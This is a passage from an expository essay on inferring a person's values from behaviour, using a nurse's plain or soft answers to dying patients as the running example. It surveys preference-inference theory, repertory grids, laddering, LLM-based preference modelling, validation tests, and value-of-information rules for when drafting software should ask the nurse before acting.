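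After years of answering questions, the nurse may also do it out of habit. Habits depend on cues, so we need a case where the cue is present but the purpose is not. For example, a patient might say "So I'm dying, am I?" with a laugh and immediately change the subject. A nurse acting from habit will probably answer, while one who respects wishes will first check whether the patient wants an answer. We can also look at the order of the conversations. If the nurse is more likely to speak plainly after another plain conversation, whoever the patient is, then some of the behavior is habit. But a habit may have started as a value, so we should also ask whether the nurse would want to keep it.

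Finally, a tired or irritable nurse may answer a direct question because avoiding it takes effort. In that case, being asked should make more difference late in a shift than early in the morning. If the nurse answers out of respect for wishes, the difference should be about the same at both times. The nurse could rate their tiredness before each conversation, because after an awkward one they may blame it on tiredness.

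Several of these reasons can apply at once, and each test relies on an assumption about people. The half-hour test, for example, relies on people acting more in line with what they care about when they have time. We can't learn this from behavior alone, even though it sounds obvious.

### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behavior. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If π is what the person does in every situation, then

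p(R) = π

We observe π and want to find *R*. The difficulty is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. In the nurse's case, all of these combinations produce plain answers for patients who ask and soft ones for patients who don't:

| What the nurse wants | How the nurse acts on it | What would help the nurse with a silent patient |
|---|---|---|
| To follow each patient's wishes | Competently | Staying gentle unless the patient wants to know |
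| To be plain with everyone | Loses courage unless asked | Help with starting the conversation |
| To go against each patient's wishes | Always picks the worst option for this aim | Going against the patient's wishes |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing in particular |

The third row is absurd, but it fits perfectly. Give the nurse 1 point for following a patient's wishes and −1 for going against them, and assume that patients want plain answers only if they ask. When a patient asks, a plain answer scores 1 and a soft one −1, and a competent nurse picks the higher score. Now reverse both the scores and the planner. The plain answer scores −1, the soft one scores 1, and a nurse who always picks the lower score gives the plain answer again. Armstrong and Mindermann write this as

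(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

This is worse than the earlier problem with the drill, where more varied situations could rule out some of the reward functions. Here the proof assumes that we already know what the person would do in every situation, so more contrast pairs can't help unless we also assume something about the planner. Choosing a cautious plan can't rule out a large loss either. For any plan, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half of the largest loss possible for any plan under any reward function.

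Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't work here if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Once a program can reproduce the nurse's behavior, the "fixed routine" explanation needs almost no extra code. Reversing the wants and the planner adds only two minus signs. A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each of the nurse's biases is and when it applies, but this is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

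Their appendix has a less artificial example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet rather than folding. She might want the money and think her cards are probably better than his. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has the better cards because he seems confident. These wants are opposites, but each leads her to call because it comes with a different belief.

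We could test what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls with the better hand and folds with the worse one, we would conclude that she wants the money. This conclusion assumes that she tries to get what she wants when she knows the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption "normative", because it defines what counts as acting sensibly and behavior alone can't establish it. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, since we constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

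### How far modest assumptions get us

If we assume that the nurse usually tries to do what they want and is fairly good at it, we can reject the last two rows of the table. If we also assume that time and training help people act on what they want, we can use the half-hour test to distinguish between the first two rows.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers preferences in this way. It models people as pursuing what they want, with some random error, but allows for false beliefs and giving in to temptation. To represent temptation, it divides the value of a future reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is how strongly the person discounts the future.

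Suppose a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 10 to someone, a donut is worth 6, and *k* is 1. When the donut shop is 5 steps away and the cafe is 8, the meal has a discounted value of 10/9 = 1.11 and the donut 6/6 = 1, so the person sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the cafe is still 3 steps away. The donut is now worth 6 and the meal is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so the person buys a donut.

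In one test, an agent ate at the donut shop on two trips out of three. On the other trip, it took a longer route to the cafe that avoided passing the shop. A program that treated every mistake as random error inferred that the agent preferred donuts. The program that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, because the longer route makes sense for someone trying to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who judged the same trips, 54% (±7 percentage points) also thought the agent preferred the cafe. That is compatible with an even split, so people's judgments were as inconclusive as the program's.

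We can look for something like the detour in the nurse's behavior. Suppose the nurse tends to avoid hard conversations at the end of a shift and has started asking colleagues to schedule them for the morning. This suggests that the nurse regards the avoidance as a lapse, because a nurse who was content with it would have no reason to ask.

Evans and colleagues used human judgments as their standard but acknowledge that the field needs alternatives. People's ideas of what is sensible also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which hearing an argument changed people's minds about which choice was rational. On a ward where families usually decide what a patient hears, observers may disagree about whether a nurse's silence is respectful or weak.

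Some errors remain hidden even under strong assumptions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a person who tries out options, sees how well they work, and gradually favors the better ones. The person may misread the results. If μ is an option's true success rate, *u* is the chance of seeing a success as a success, and *v* is the chance of mistaking a failure for one, then the option appears to succeed at the rate

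ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose plain speech goes well with 60% of patients, and the nurse notices every good reaction but mistakes half of the bad ones for good. Plain speech then seems to the nurse to go well 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% of the time. If both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, this nurse will behave exactly like an accurate nurse whose patients do react well 80% of the time, so we can't tell the two apart by watching what they do.

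Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect strong confirmation bias, the tendency to dismiss results that contradict a confident belief, by making an option fail many times in a row. Someone with this bias will stay with the option after an unbiased person has given up on it. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on what the person already believes, and it would be wrong to make a series of conversations with dying patients go badly in order to run it. But the proof only covers observers who see only the person's actions. We can also ask patients how the conversation went and compare their answers with the nurse's impression.

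### Estimating preferences and errors together

One way to handle errors is to estimate them together with preferences, so that a poor choice doesn't automatically count as evidence of what someone wants. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried this with three language models whose preferences they had assigned. They wrote 24 preference profiles for the models, such as caring only about one's own earnings or only about the environment. Each model then played three games with a scripted partner: contributing to a shared fund, paying to prevent a shared loss, and using a common resource that could run out.

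From the choices, the researchers estimated how much each agent cared about money, how it weighed its own earnings against its partner's, and how much it cared about inequality and the environment. They also estimated how consistently it chose better actions, how much it discounted later rounds, how often it looked only one round ahead, how much it repeated itself, and how often it acted at random. With 11 possible actions in each round, the probability of an action is

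P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(full planning) + ω × P(one round ahead)] + ε/11

ε is the rate of random actions, and ω is how often the agent looks only one round ahead. The other three tendencies affect the two probabilities inside the brackets. If ε is 0.1, ω is 0.2, and an action has a probability of 0.6 under full planning and 0.1 when looking one round ahead, its overall probability is about 0.46.

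Across the three games, the estimated preferences had correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 with the assigned ones. Extreme profiles were easy to recognize. Agents told to care only about their own share of the earnings had an average estimate of 0.05 for concern about their partner, and those told to care only about their partner's share had 0.93. Finer differences mostly disappeared in the estimates. Agents assigned a weight of 0.33 on money were estimated at 0.47, and those assigned 0.5 were estimated at 0.48.

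The profile that cared only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. The method estimated that weight at 0.99 and 0.88 in two of the games but 0.42 in the resource game. Either the method misjudged the agents in that game or the agents didn't follow their instructions. Overall, the researchers found some support for the second explanation, because the estimated preferences predicted choices in new scenarios better than the assigned ones did, even after the researchers re-estimated the errors to fit the assigned preferences. Predictions also got worse when they assumed near-perfect planning and estimated only the preferences.

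Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from errors, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Their method assumes that agents mostly plan well and pursue what they want, and departs from this only when the choices require it. The agents were also told exactly how their partner would behave, so the researchers didn't have to guess what the agents believed, as we usually would with a nurse.

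The study gives another reason to check the nurse's written answers against behavior on the ward. The researchers asked the same models, without any assigned profile, standard one-off questions about dividing money and helping the environment. In their answers, the models weighted their partner's earnings about as heavily as their own. In the games, they gave their partner's earnings almost no weight, though people may not show the same gap between answers and behavior.

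### Repertory grids

Psychologists used contrasts to find out what matters to people long before language models existed. George Kelly, a psychologist and counselor, developed the repertory grid to explore how clients saw the people in their lives. *Construct repertory test (The method of triads)* describes the original version, in which the client named 20 or 30 people who fitted particular roles and then compared them three at a time.

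A recent example is *Construing motherhood across generations in Taiwan’s social transition*, in which mothers compared 12 figures, including their actual self, their ideal self, their own mother and their mother-in-law. For each group of three figures, the interviewer asked for an important way in which two were alike and different from the third. The mother then named the opposite of that quality, which gave a scale such as happy to sad. After collecting ten of these "constructs", the interviewer had her rate the figures on them.

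We could give the nurse three conversations to compare instead of three people. The nurse might say that two of the patients "saw it coming" and the third was "caught off guard", which may be a feature that no outsider had listed. The nurse would then rate a dozen conversations on this scale, and we could check whether the ratings predict plain speech better than the patient's question does. Asking for a comparison sounds less like an accusation than asking the nurse to explain their behavior, and it doesn't assume the nurse had a reason. But the nurse may name a difference that didn't affect what they said to the patients.

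Smith (2000), in *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, interviewed 20 primary school teachers three times over a year and found that most measures of the structure of their grids stayed very stable. That is encouraging, since a lasting priority should show up in more than one interview, but someone can describe the world consistently without acting on that description.

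### Laddering

Laddering is meant to get from the features a grid produces to values by repeatedly asking why something matters. In Hinkle's version, as *Does religious faith contribute to the preservation of personal value system* describes it, the interviewer asks which end of a construct is more important to the person and why, then keeps asking why each answer is important. The interviewer stops when the person can't or won't go further, or repeats an earlier answer. The last new answer is the "ultimate" construct.

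A ladder for the nurse might look like this:

1. The patient asked.
2. Asking means that he is ready to hear it.
3. People who are ready can take in what the news means.
4. They can then decide how to spend the time they have left.

Another nurse might start from the same first step and continue with "he would complain if I dodged it" and "complaints go on my record". So laddering can sometimes distinguish a value from pressure. But every "why" assumes there is another reason, and people who run out of real reasons may confabulate. The higher steps also tend to be things that almost everyone would claim to value. It therefore seems best to check each step. For example, if the patient's readiness is what matters to the first nurse, we would expect that nurse to also speak plainly with a patient who has never asked but has already planned her funeral.

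Kilwinger and van Dam (2021) combined both techniques in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited* to study how 31 Ugandan farmers chose where to get banana plants. The farmers compared sources such as a nursery, a neighbor and a laboratory three at a time, and the interviewers built ladders from the differences. The researchers merged the ladders into one map, leaving out links that came up too rarely.

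The map depended heavily on how the researchers counted. When they counted every mention of a link, 60% of the personal values that farmers had named appeared on the map. When they counted each farmer only once per link, 24% did, even though both maps showed a similar share of all the links. This happened because different ladders from one person often lead to the same place, so the upper links get repeated. Likewise, if we built ten ladders with the nurse, "dignity" at the top of all ten would look like strong evidence, but the nurse may have taken the same last two steps each time.

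A value that doesn't appear in a ladder may still matter. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine two groups of farmers who use few pesticides to save money, but only one group also mentions health. The other group may care less about health, may not know that pesticides are harmful, or may be organic farmers who never think about pesticides. It can also be unclear which step is the means and which is the end. Some farmers wanted to expand their farms to earn more money, while others wanted more money to expand their farms.

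A language model can do part of this work. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' method, a model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 scales. Like Kelly's constructs, each scale has two ends, such as "public" and "private" for moral dilemmas. In experiments where 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose movies, predictions were more accurate when they were based on these scales, and letting people correct what the system had inferred about them could improve accuracy further.

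Here the model generates the scales, and everyone gets the same ones. A grid interview is useful partly because the nurse might say "caught off guard", which a model that has never met the patients is unlikely to suggest. A sensible compromise would be to let the nurse name the differences and have the model look for scales that mean the same thing. The model could also ask the "why" questions in a ladder, as long as it doesn't suggest answers.

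### Do differences between situations last?

All of this assumes that the way a person's behavior varies reflects something stable about them. Psychologists once doubted this, because people who are honest or aggressive in one situation are often not in another. Walter Mischel, who had done much to raise the doubt, and Yuichi Shoda later argued that the variation itself has a stable pattern. They described it with "if-then" statements, such as that a child gets aggressive if an adult tells him off but not if another child teases him. Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright observed children at a summer camp and reported in 1994 that such patterns tended to recur, though more reliably for some kinds of behavior than for others.

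An average would hide these patterns. Two nurses might each speak plainly in half of their conversations, one mostly when patients ask and the other mostly when the doctor is away. To see whether a pattern lasts, we can compare odd and even weeks. Suppose the first nurse speaks plainly to 80% of patients who ask and 20% of those who don't in odd weeks. If the figures for even weeks are 75% and 30%, the pattern has lasted. If they are 45% and 55%, we should doubt that there was a pattern. Even a stable pattern may not be a value, because habits and fears can also last for years.

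In 2003, Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared how important people considered ten values with how often they behaved in ways that express them. People who valued tradition or excitement acted on those values much more than others did. The connection between values and behavior was weak for benevolence, conformity, security and achievement. Bardi and Schwartz suggested that social norms partly explained this, since people who are expected to be helpful often help whether or not they care much about it.

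Nursing has strong norms of this kind. When staff on a ward must answer patients' questions, we learn little about any one nurse's values from plain answers. We would learn more from choices left to the nurse, such as whether to go back after a shift to a patient who seemed to have something else to ask.

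## Testing an inferred value before a system acts on it

Suppose the interviews and written cases all suggest that the nurse values respecting patients' wishes, and a hospital wants software that drafts replies to patients as the nurse would. Before anyone builds it, the inferred value should predict something the nurse does that wasn't used to infer it.

In weights to words, a language model writes reasons for choices and condenses them into a few scales. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran an unusually thorough test of the method on 899 people, checking whether it helped predict their choices and whether they liked what it concluded about them. The two checks sometimes gave conflicting results.

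### How weights to words works

The method needs a collection of options, such as 100 films, and an embedding, which turns each option's description into a long list of numbers (4,096 here) so that similar descriptions get similar lists. It has five steps:

1. Pick 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. Have a language model write five reasons for choosing each option in a pair, which gives about 1,000 reasons.
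3. Have the model merge the reasons into themes and condense those into 10 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films or "moral integrity" for dilemmas.
4. For each dimension, have the model judge which of two options has more of it, in both orders, and turn many such judgments into a score for every option.
5. Find the direction in the embedding that best reproduces those scores.

The last step links the words to the numbers. A direction is a list of 4,096 weights. If we multiply a film's numbers by the weights for emotional depth and add up the results, we get roughly the film's score for emotional depth. With φ(a) for the embedding of option *a* and sₖ(a) for its score on dimension *k*, the direction vₖ is the one that minimizes

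Σ (sₖ(a) − vₖ · φ(a))² + α‖vₖ‖²

where the second term keeps the weights small. For a choice between *a* and *b*, the method computes how far apart the options are on each dimension and turns the differences into a probability:

uₖ = vₖ · (φ(a) − φ(b))

P(choose a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁u₁ + … + θ₁₀u₁₀))

Each θ represents how much the viewer cares about one dimension. Suppose film *a* scores 0.5 higher than the other film on emotional depth and 0.2 lower on humor, and the viewer's weights for these are 2 and 1. The sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which gives the viewer a 69% chance of picking film *a*. With named dimensions, the model has to estimate only ten weights from a handful of choices, instead of 4,096.

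People can also correct the system. After each choice it shows three guesses, such as "You love emotional depth", and the person affirms or removes each one. In another version, the person picks a level from "prefer to skip" to "love". These responses give a second estimate of the weights, θ̄, and the final weights minimize

−Σ log P(observed choice) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term favors weights that fit the choices, the second favors small weights, and the third favors weights close to what the person said. A larger μ gives the person's statements more influence, and they have none when μ is zero.

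All of this compares the options within one choice, so it addresses the alternative question of why someone picked this film rather than that one. No step compares two situations in which the same person acted differently. But the researchers' method of checking their results carries over to contrast pairs.

### Predictions and approval come apart

In one experiment, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers predicted each choice from the other 19.

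For participants who only made choices, the researchers compared the named dimensions with ten random directions in the embedding. The other participants also gave feedback, and the researchers compared the named dimensions with and without it. These participants saw two summaries of their preferences, one that used their feedback and one that didn't, and said which they preferred.

The researchers calculated accuracy twice. The first calculation used the fixed values of μ and λ that produced the summaries people saw in the live experiment. The second used better values, which the researchers picked afterwards for each group of participants using data from the other groups. Accuracy gains are in percentage points, and a preference of 0 means people liked both summaries equally.

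| | Gain, tuned settings | Gain, live settings | Preference for summary with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: named instead of random dimensions | +8.1 | +7.3 | |
| Dilemmas: affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas: choose a level | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films: named instead of random dimensions | +6.8 | +4.6 | |
| Films: affirm or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
| Films: choose a level | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

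On films, affirming and removing guesses did not improve accuracy, yet people clearly preferred the resulting summaries. The mismatch is starker at the live settings, which produced the summaries people judged. There, neither kind of feedback improved film predictions by a statistically significant amount, but the preference for the summaries was about twice as strong as on dilemmas, where feedback helped more. Four rows are too few to show that approval falls as accuracy rises, but they give no sign that the two rise together.

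Feedback helped most after only a few choices and helped less as choices accumulated. This is mildly encouraging for contrast pairs, where we usually have few observations.

The named dimensions predicted people's choices much better than random directions, but random directions are a weak baseline. A stronger one is principal components analysis, a standard technique that finds the ten directions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions did better than these unnamed directions on dilemmas and about as well on films. Names such as "emotional depth" make the model easier to read and correct, but its accuracy doesn't show that viewers choose films for those reasons.

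The same problem arises when a model writes out whole principles. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied systems that condense thousands of choices between chatbot answers into a list of principles. Different procedures could produce lists that predicted new choices equally well but differed substantially in content.

### Why approval is weak evidence

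One simple explanation for the film result is that a summary that uses people's feedback partly repeats what they just told the system, so it looks right to them. The summary may also be right about their taste and still not predict their choices, because someone who generally loves emotional depth in films may want a comedy tonight.

People also approve of descriptions that aren't about them. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of fortune-telling with chatbots on Chinese social media, attributes much of the readings' apparent accuracy to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to take statements that fit almost anyone as personal insights. In *AI and My Values*, 18 of 20 participants agreed that a chart of values drawn from their chats was accurate. But when a chatbot answered questions on their behalf using *random* values, participants rated its answers at about the midpoint between "not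 like me at all" and "very much like me". Answers based on their real chats scored higher, at 77% of the way up the scale, so the ratings were informative. The gap between the two scores is the useful measure, and finding it requires testing random values too.

Participants in the same study also compared two value profiles, one from the model and one from their own survey answers, without knowing which was which. Five of the 20 chose the model's profile.

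Showing someone an inference about them can also change the opinion we use to check it. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had a model use 20 office workers' messages and meetings to rate how they communicate. The workers had already rated themselves, and some revised their own ratings after seeing the quotes the model gave as evidence. They may have learned something true, or the quotes may have swayed them. The model also tended to overrate people on socially desirable traits, and people are least likely to object to errors of that kind.

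"Respects patients' wishes" is a highly desirable description of a nurse. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses "respect autonomy" as an example of a principle that most people endorse when asked, perhaps without a considered view about it. A nurse who argues well for the value may still not have acted on it, since people in the choice blindness experiments defended answers they had never given.

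We should still ask the nurse, because a value can explain someone's behavior without making it acceptable for software to act on that value for them. If the nurse softens bad news when tired but wishes they didn't, a system shouldn't copy that, however well it predicts the nurse's behavior. People's corrections can also be informative, as they were on the dilemmas. It seems reasonable to let the nurse veto an inferred value, but not to count the nurse's approval as a successful test.

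### What 20 choices can show

Suppose we predict 20 of the nurse's held-out choices and get 12 right. The standard error, which measures how far a result like this typically strays by luck, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 60% runs from 38% to 82%. Someone flipping a coin would get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time.

This makes small gains impossible to confirm for one person. On 20 choices, a gain of 8.1 points is fewer than two extra correct predictions, and 4.5 points is fewer than one. Wojtowicz and colleagues could detect such gains because they averaged over about 150 people per group. The effect size they report for affirming and removing on dilemmas implies that the gain varied between people with a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. Dividing that by the square root of the 146 participants gives a standard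 error of about 1 point for the average gain. So we can be confident that feedback helped on average without knowing which people it helped.

More choices would eventually fix this. Suppose two explanations of the nurse's behavior make different predictions for 30% of choices, and one is right 8 percentage points more often overall. We would need about 180 choices for that difference to be twice its standard error.

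We shouldn't expect even the correct explanation to be 100% accurate. In the controversial kidney cases that Boerstler and colleagues used, even someone who knew a participant's usual answers perfectly would mispredict about one in eight. People also tended to be less consistent on cases they found difficult or took longer over. To find the highest accuracy we can expect for this nurse, we can repeat some cases and record how long each answer takes.

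*PRISM-X* (2026) used people's own consistency as a benchmark for simulated users. The simulated users reproduced the group's overall preferences among chatbots with a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99. They predicted individuals' rankings better than chance, but less well than people's own repeated rankings did. A system can therefore predict what nurses generally prefer very accurately but predict a particular nurse's preferences only moderately well.

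### Testing the procedure

Much of the testing can happen before the nurse needs to be involved. The plan proposed below combines five tests. Researchers have tried versions of most of them separately, but nobody seems to have tried the whole plan on contrast pairs.

| Test | Version for the nurse | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Planted values | Simulated nurses whose reasons we chose | Tried for choices between options |
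| Sham pairs | The same case, answered differently by chance | Related controls in other fields; proposed here |
| Blind baseline | Predictions made without seeing the nurse's behavior | Tried in other tasks |
| Held-out choices | New cases for which the explanations disagree | Tried with ordinary choices; chosen cases are proposed |
| One changed feature | The old patient's case, except that she asks | Tried with planted values; proposed for a real person's values |

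With simulated people, we know the true values. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated people who each cared about two or three of the ten dimensions and chose with some randomness. After 20 choices, the named dimensions predicted 58.7% of held-out choices on dilemmas and 64.7% on films, compared with 52.2% and 55.1% for random directions. These scores are modest, given that the simulated people followed the same choice formula that the system assumes.

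The simulation measured how well the system predicted choices, but we also need to know whether it found the planted dimensions. We could create simulated nurses who respect wishes, want to spare distress, fear complaints, act from habit or are tired, and count how often the procedure identifies the right reason. For the tired nurses, it should report that no value was involved. Some of the nurses should have unusual reasons.

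We could first tie each value to a surface feature, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did. We would then add a few examples that separate the two and measure how many it takes to change the model's answer.

A careful human also has to be able to infer a planted value from the user's behavior, or a model's failure to find it shouldn't count as an error. For *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how AI assistants remember people's preferences, two annotators read 112 conversations with simulated users and judged whether a reader could work out each planted preference from the user's reactions.

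**Sham pairs** are pairs with nothing to explain. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes the logic behind such checks, which is that a real effect shouldn't appear where it can't exist. For example, economists who study a new law often check whether its supposed effect was already there before the law passed. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies a similar idea to claims about how AI models explain themselves. It runs data with shuffled labels through the same procedure, so any effect that appears must come from the procedure.

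To make a sham pair, we could show the nurse the same written case in two different weeks and keep the cases that got different answers. No feature of the case can explain the change, so a model given the two identical copies should report that. For a harder version, we could add a detail to one copy after the nurse has given both answers, such as a daughter in the room. The nurse never saw this detail, so it can't be the reason for the change. But one pair doesn't give the model enough information to rule it out, and naming the daughter would be a sensible guess. The harder version therefore tests the whole procedure, including the repeated observations meant to filter out chance differences.

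Suppose the procedure correctly names the planted value for 90% of simulated nurses who have one, but also names a value for 60% of sham pairs. If we thought there was a 50% chance that a value was involved, getting a named value should raise that chance only to 60%. If the procedure named a value for only 10% of sham pairs, the same result would raise the chance to 90%.

The test should include a blind baseline, which is a model that makes predictions without seeing the nurse's behavior, since GPT-5.5 could identify most household preferences about handling and placement without watching anyone. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared generic and personalized versions of the same models on 14,682 decisions that users had made, which shows how much the personal information adds.

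We should include an even simpler baseline that always predicts the most common answer. If the nurse speaks plainly 70% of the time, always predicting "plain" is 70% accurate, so an explanation with 68% accuracy hasn't yet improved our predictions. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict which parts of a personalized research tool's output real users had disliked. None did significantly better than always giving the more common answer.

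### Testing the nurse

If the procedure passes, we can test the explanation of this nurse's behavior. First we write down what each explanation predicts for each new case, because a phrase like "respects patients' wishes" can be applied in different ways. When Clifford and colleagues kept a list of principles fixed but switched the decision method from a language model's overall judgment to a majority vote among the principles, the two methods agreed only 73% of the time. If we wait for the nurse's answers before deciding what respect requires, we can make the explanation fit almost any answer.

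| Written case | Respects wishes | Finds questions hard to dodge | Gives in to families |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wrote that she wants to know everything, but doesn't ask. She is alone. | Plain | Soft | Plain |
| He wrote that he would rather not know, then asks in passing. He is alone. | Soft, or checks first | Plain | Plain |
| The old patient asks directly at the end of a shift, with her daughter there. | Plain | Plain | Soft |

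The third case is the held-out choice from the start. It repeats the original conversation with the old patient, except that she now asks. A plain answer would show that asking can change this nurse's behavior even with the other differences in place. It would also count against the explanation that the nurse gives in to families. But it wouldn't separate respect for wishes from finding questions hard to dodge, because both predict a plain answer. A soft answer wouldn't rule out asking as a factor, since the nurse may need the patient both to ask and to be alone. We should therefore also test the young patient's case without his question.

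The first two cases separate those explanations, and a few like them provide far more evidence than 20 ordinary choices. Suppose the nurse acts on the true reason 85% of the time. Each answer that fits respect for wishes but not the difficulty of dodging questions multiplies the odds in favor of respect by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each answer the other way divides them by the same amount. If five of six answers fit respect, the odds in its favor grow by a factor of 5.7⁴, or about 1,000. If four fit, they grow by a factor of about 32, and if three fit, they don't change.

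These odds compare only two explanations, and a third we haven't thought of might predict the same answers. They also assume the six cases are independent, but a nurse who misreads one form may misread them all. The answers also show only what the nurse says they would do, so the last step is to predict what they will do in a few real conversations on the ward where the patient's recorded wishes conflict with the patient's questions. If the nurse's behavior there contradicts the written answers, the software should follow neither until we know why.

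### When to act, ask or leave the matter open

Testing will rarely make us certain, so the software needs a rule for acting on what it has. PLGA asks the user whenever its explanations are too evenly spread, which ignores what a mistake would cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose comparing the expected result of acting now with the expected result of acting after an answer:

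value now = max over actions of Σ P(explanation) × U(action, explanation)

gain from asking = expected value after the answer − value now

Here *U* is how good an action would be if that explanation were true. The system should ask the person when the gain from asking outweighs the bother to them.

Suppose software drafts a nurse's replies to patients. A patient writes to ask how long she has to live, and her notes suggest that she would take the news badly. If the nurse respects patients' wishes, the right draft is plain. If the nurse mainly wants to spare distress, the right draft is soft. After testing, we give the first explanation a probability of 80% and the second 20%. A right draft earns 10 points, leaving the message for the nurse to write earns 0, and asking the nurse a question loses 2. A wrong draft loses 50 points if the software sends it by itself, but only 3 if the nurse reads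 it first and has to rewrite it.

| Cost of a wrong draft | Chance the nurse's answer is right | Value now | Value after asking | Gain | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | Ask |
| 50 | 60% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Leave it to the nurse |
| 3 | 90% | 7.4 | 8.7 | 1.3 | Draft a plain reply |

The two explanations have the same probabilities in every row, and under PLGA's threshold the software would go ahead with the plain draft each time. In the first row, going ahead has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, which is worse than doing nothing.

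The second row shows how confabulation affects this calculation. If the nurse's account of their own reasons is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, asking for it isn't worth the interruption, even though the stakes are high. In that case it makes more sense to ask what the nurse wants to say to this patient, which the nurse can decide without knowing the reasons for their past behavior.

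In Dong and colleagues' experiments, which included guessing games, medical diagnosis and flight booking, this approach matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extended it to cases where the user can correct the assistant afterwards. As in the third row, acting first was often better when corrections were easy. On household tasks, their system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they were given more room to think. But the users in that study were simulated by a language model that had been told what the user wanted, so it had clearer information about those preferences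 than people often have about their own.

Asking again is useful only if the answer could change what the software does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that a question has no positive information value if its answer doesn't change the system's beliefs, its permissions, or the quality of its options. If the nurse has already said "I don't know", a new written case that separates the remaining explanations is a better use of the nurse's time than repeating the question.

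The software can keep both explanations and act when they lead to the same action. A patient who asks directly and seems ready for the answer should get a plain reply whether the nurse respects patients' wishes or wants to spare them distress, so the software can draft one without knowing which explanation is true.
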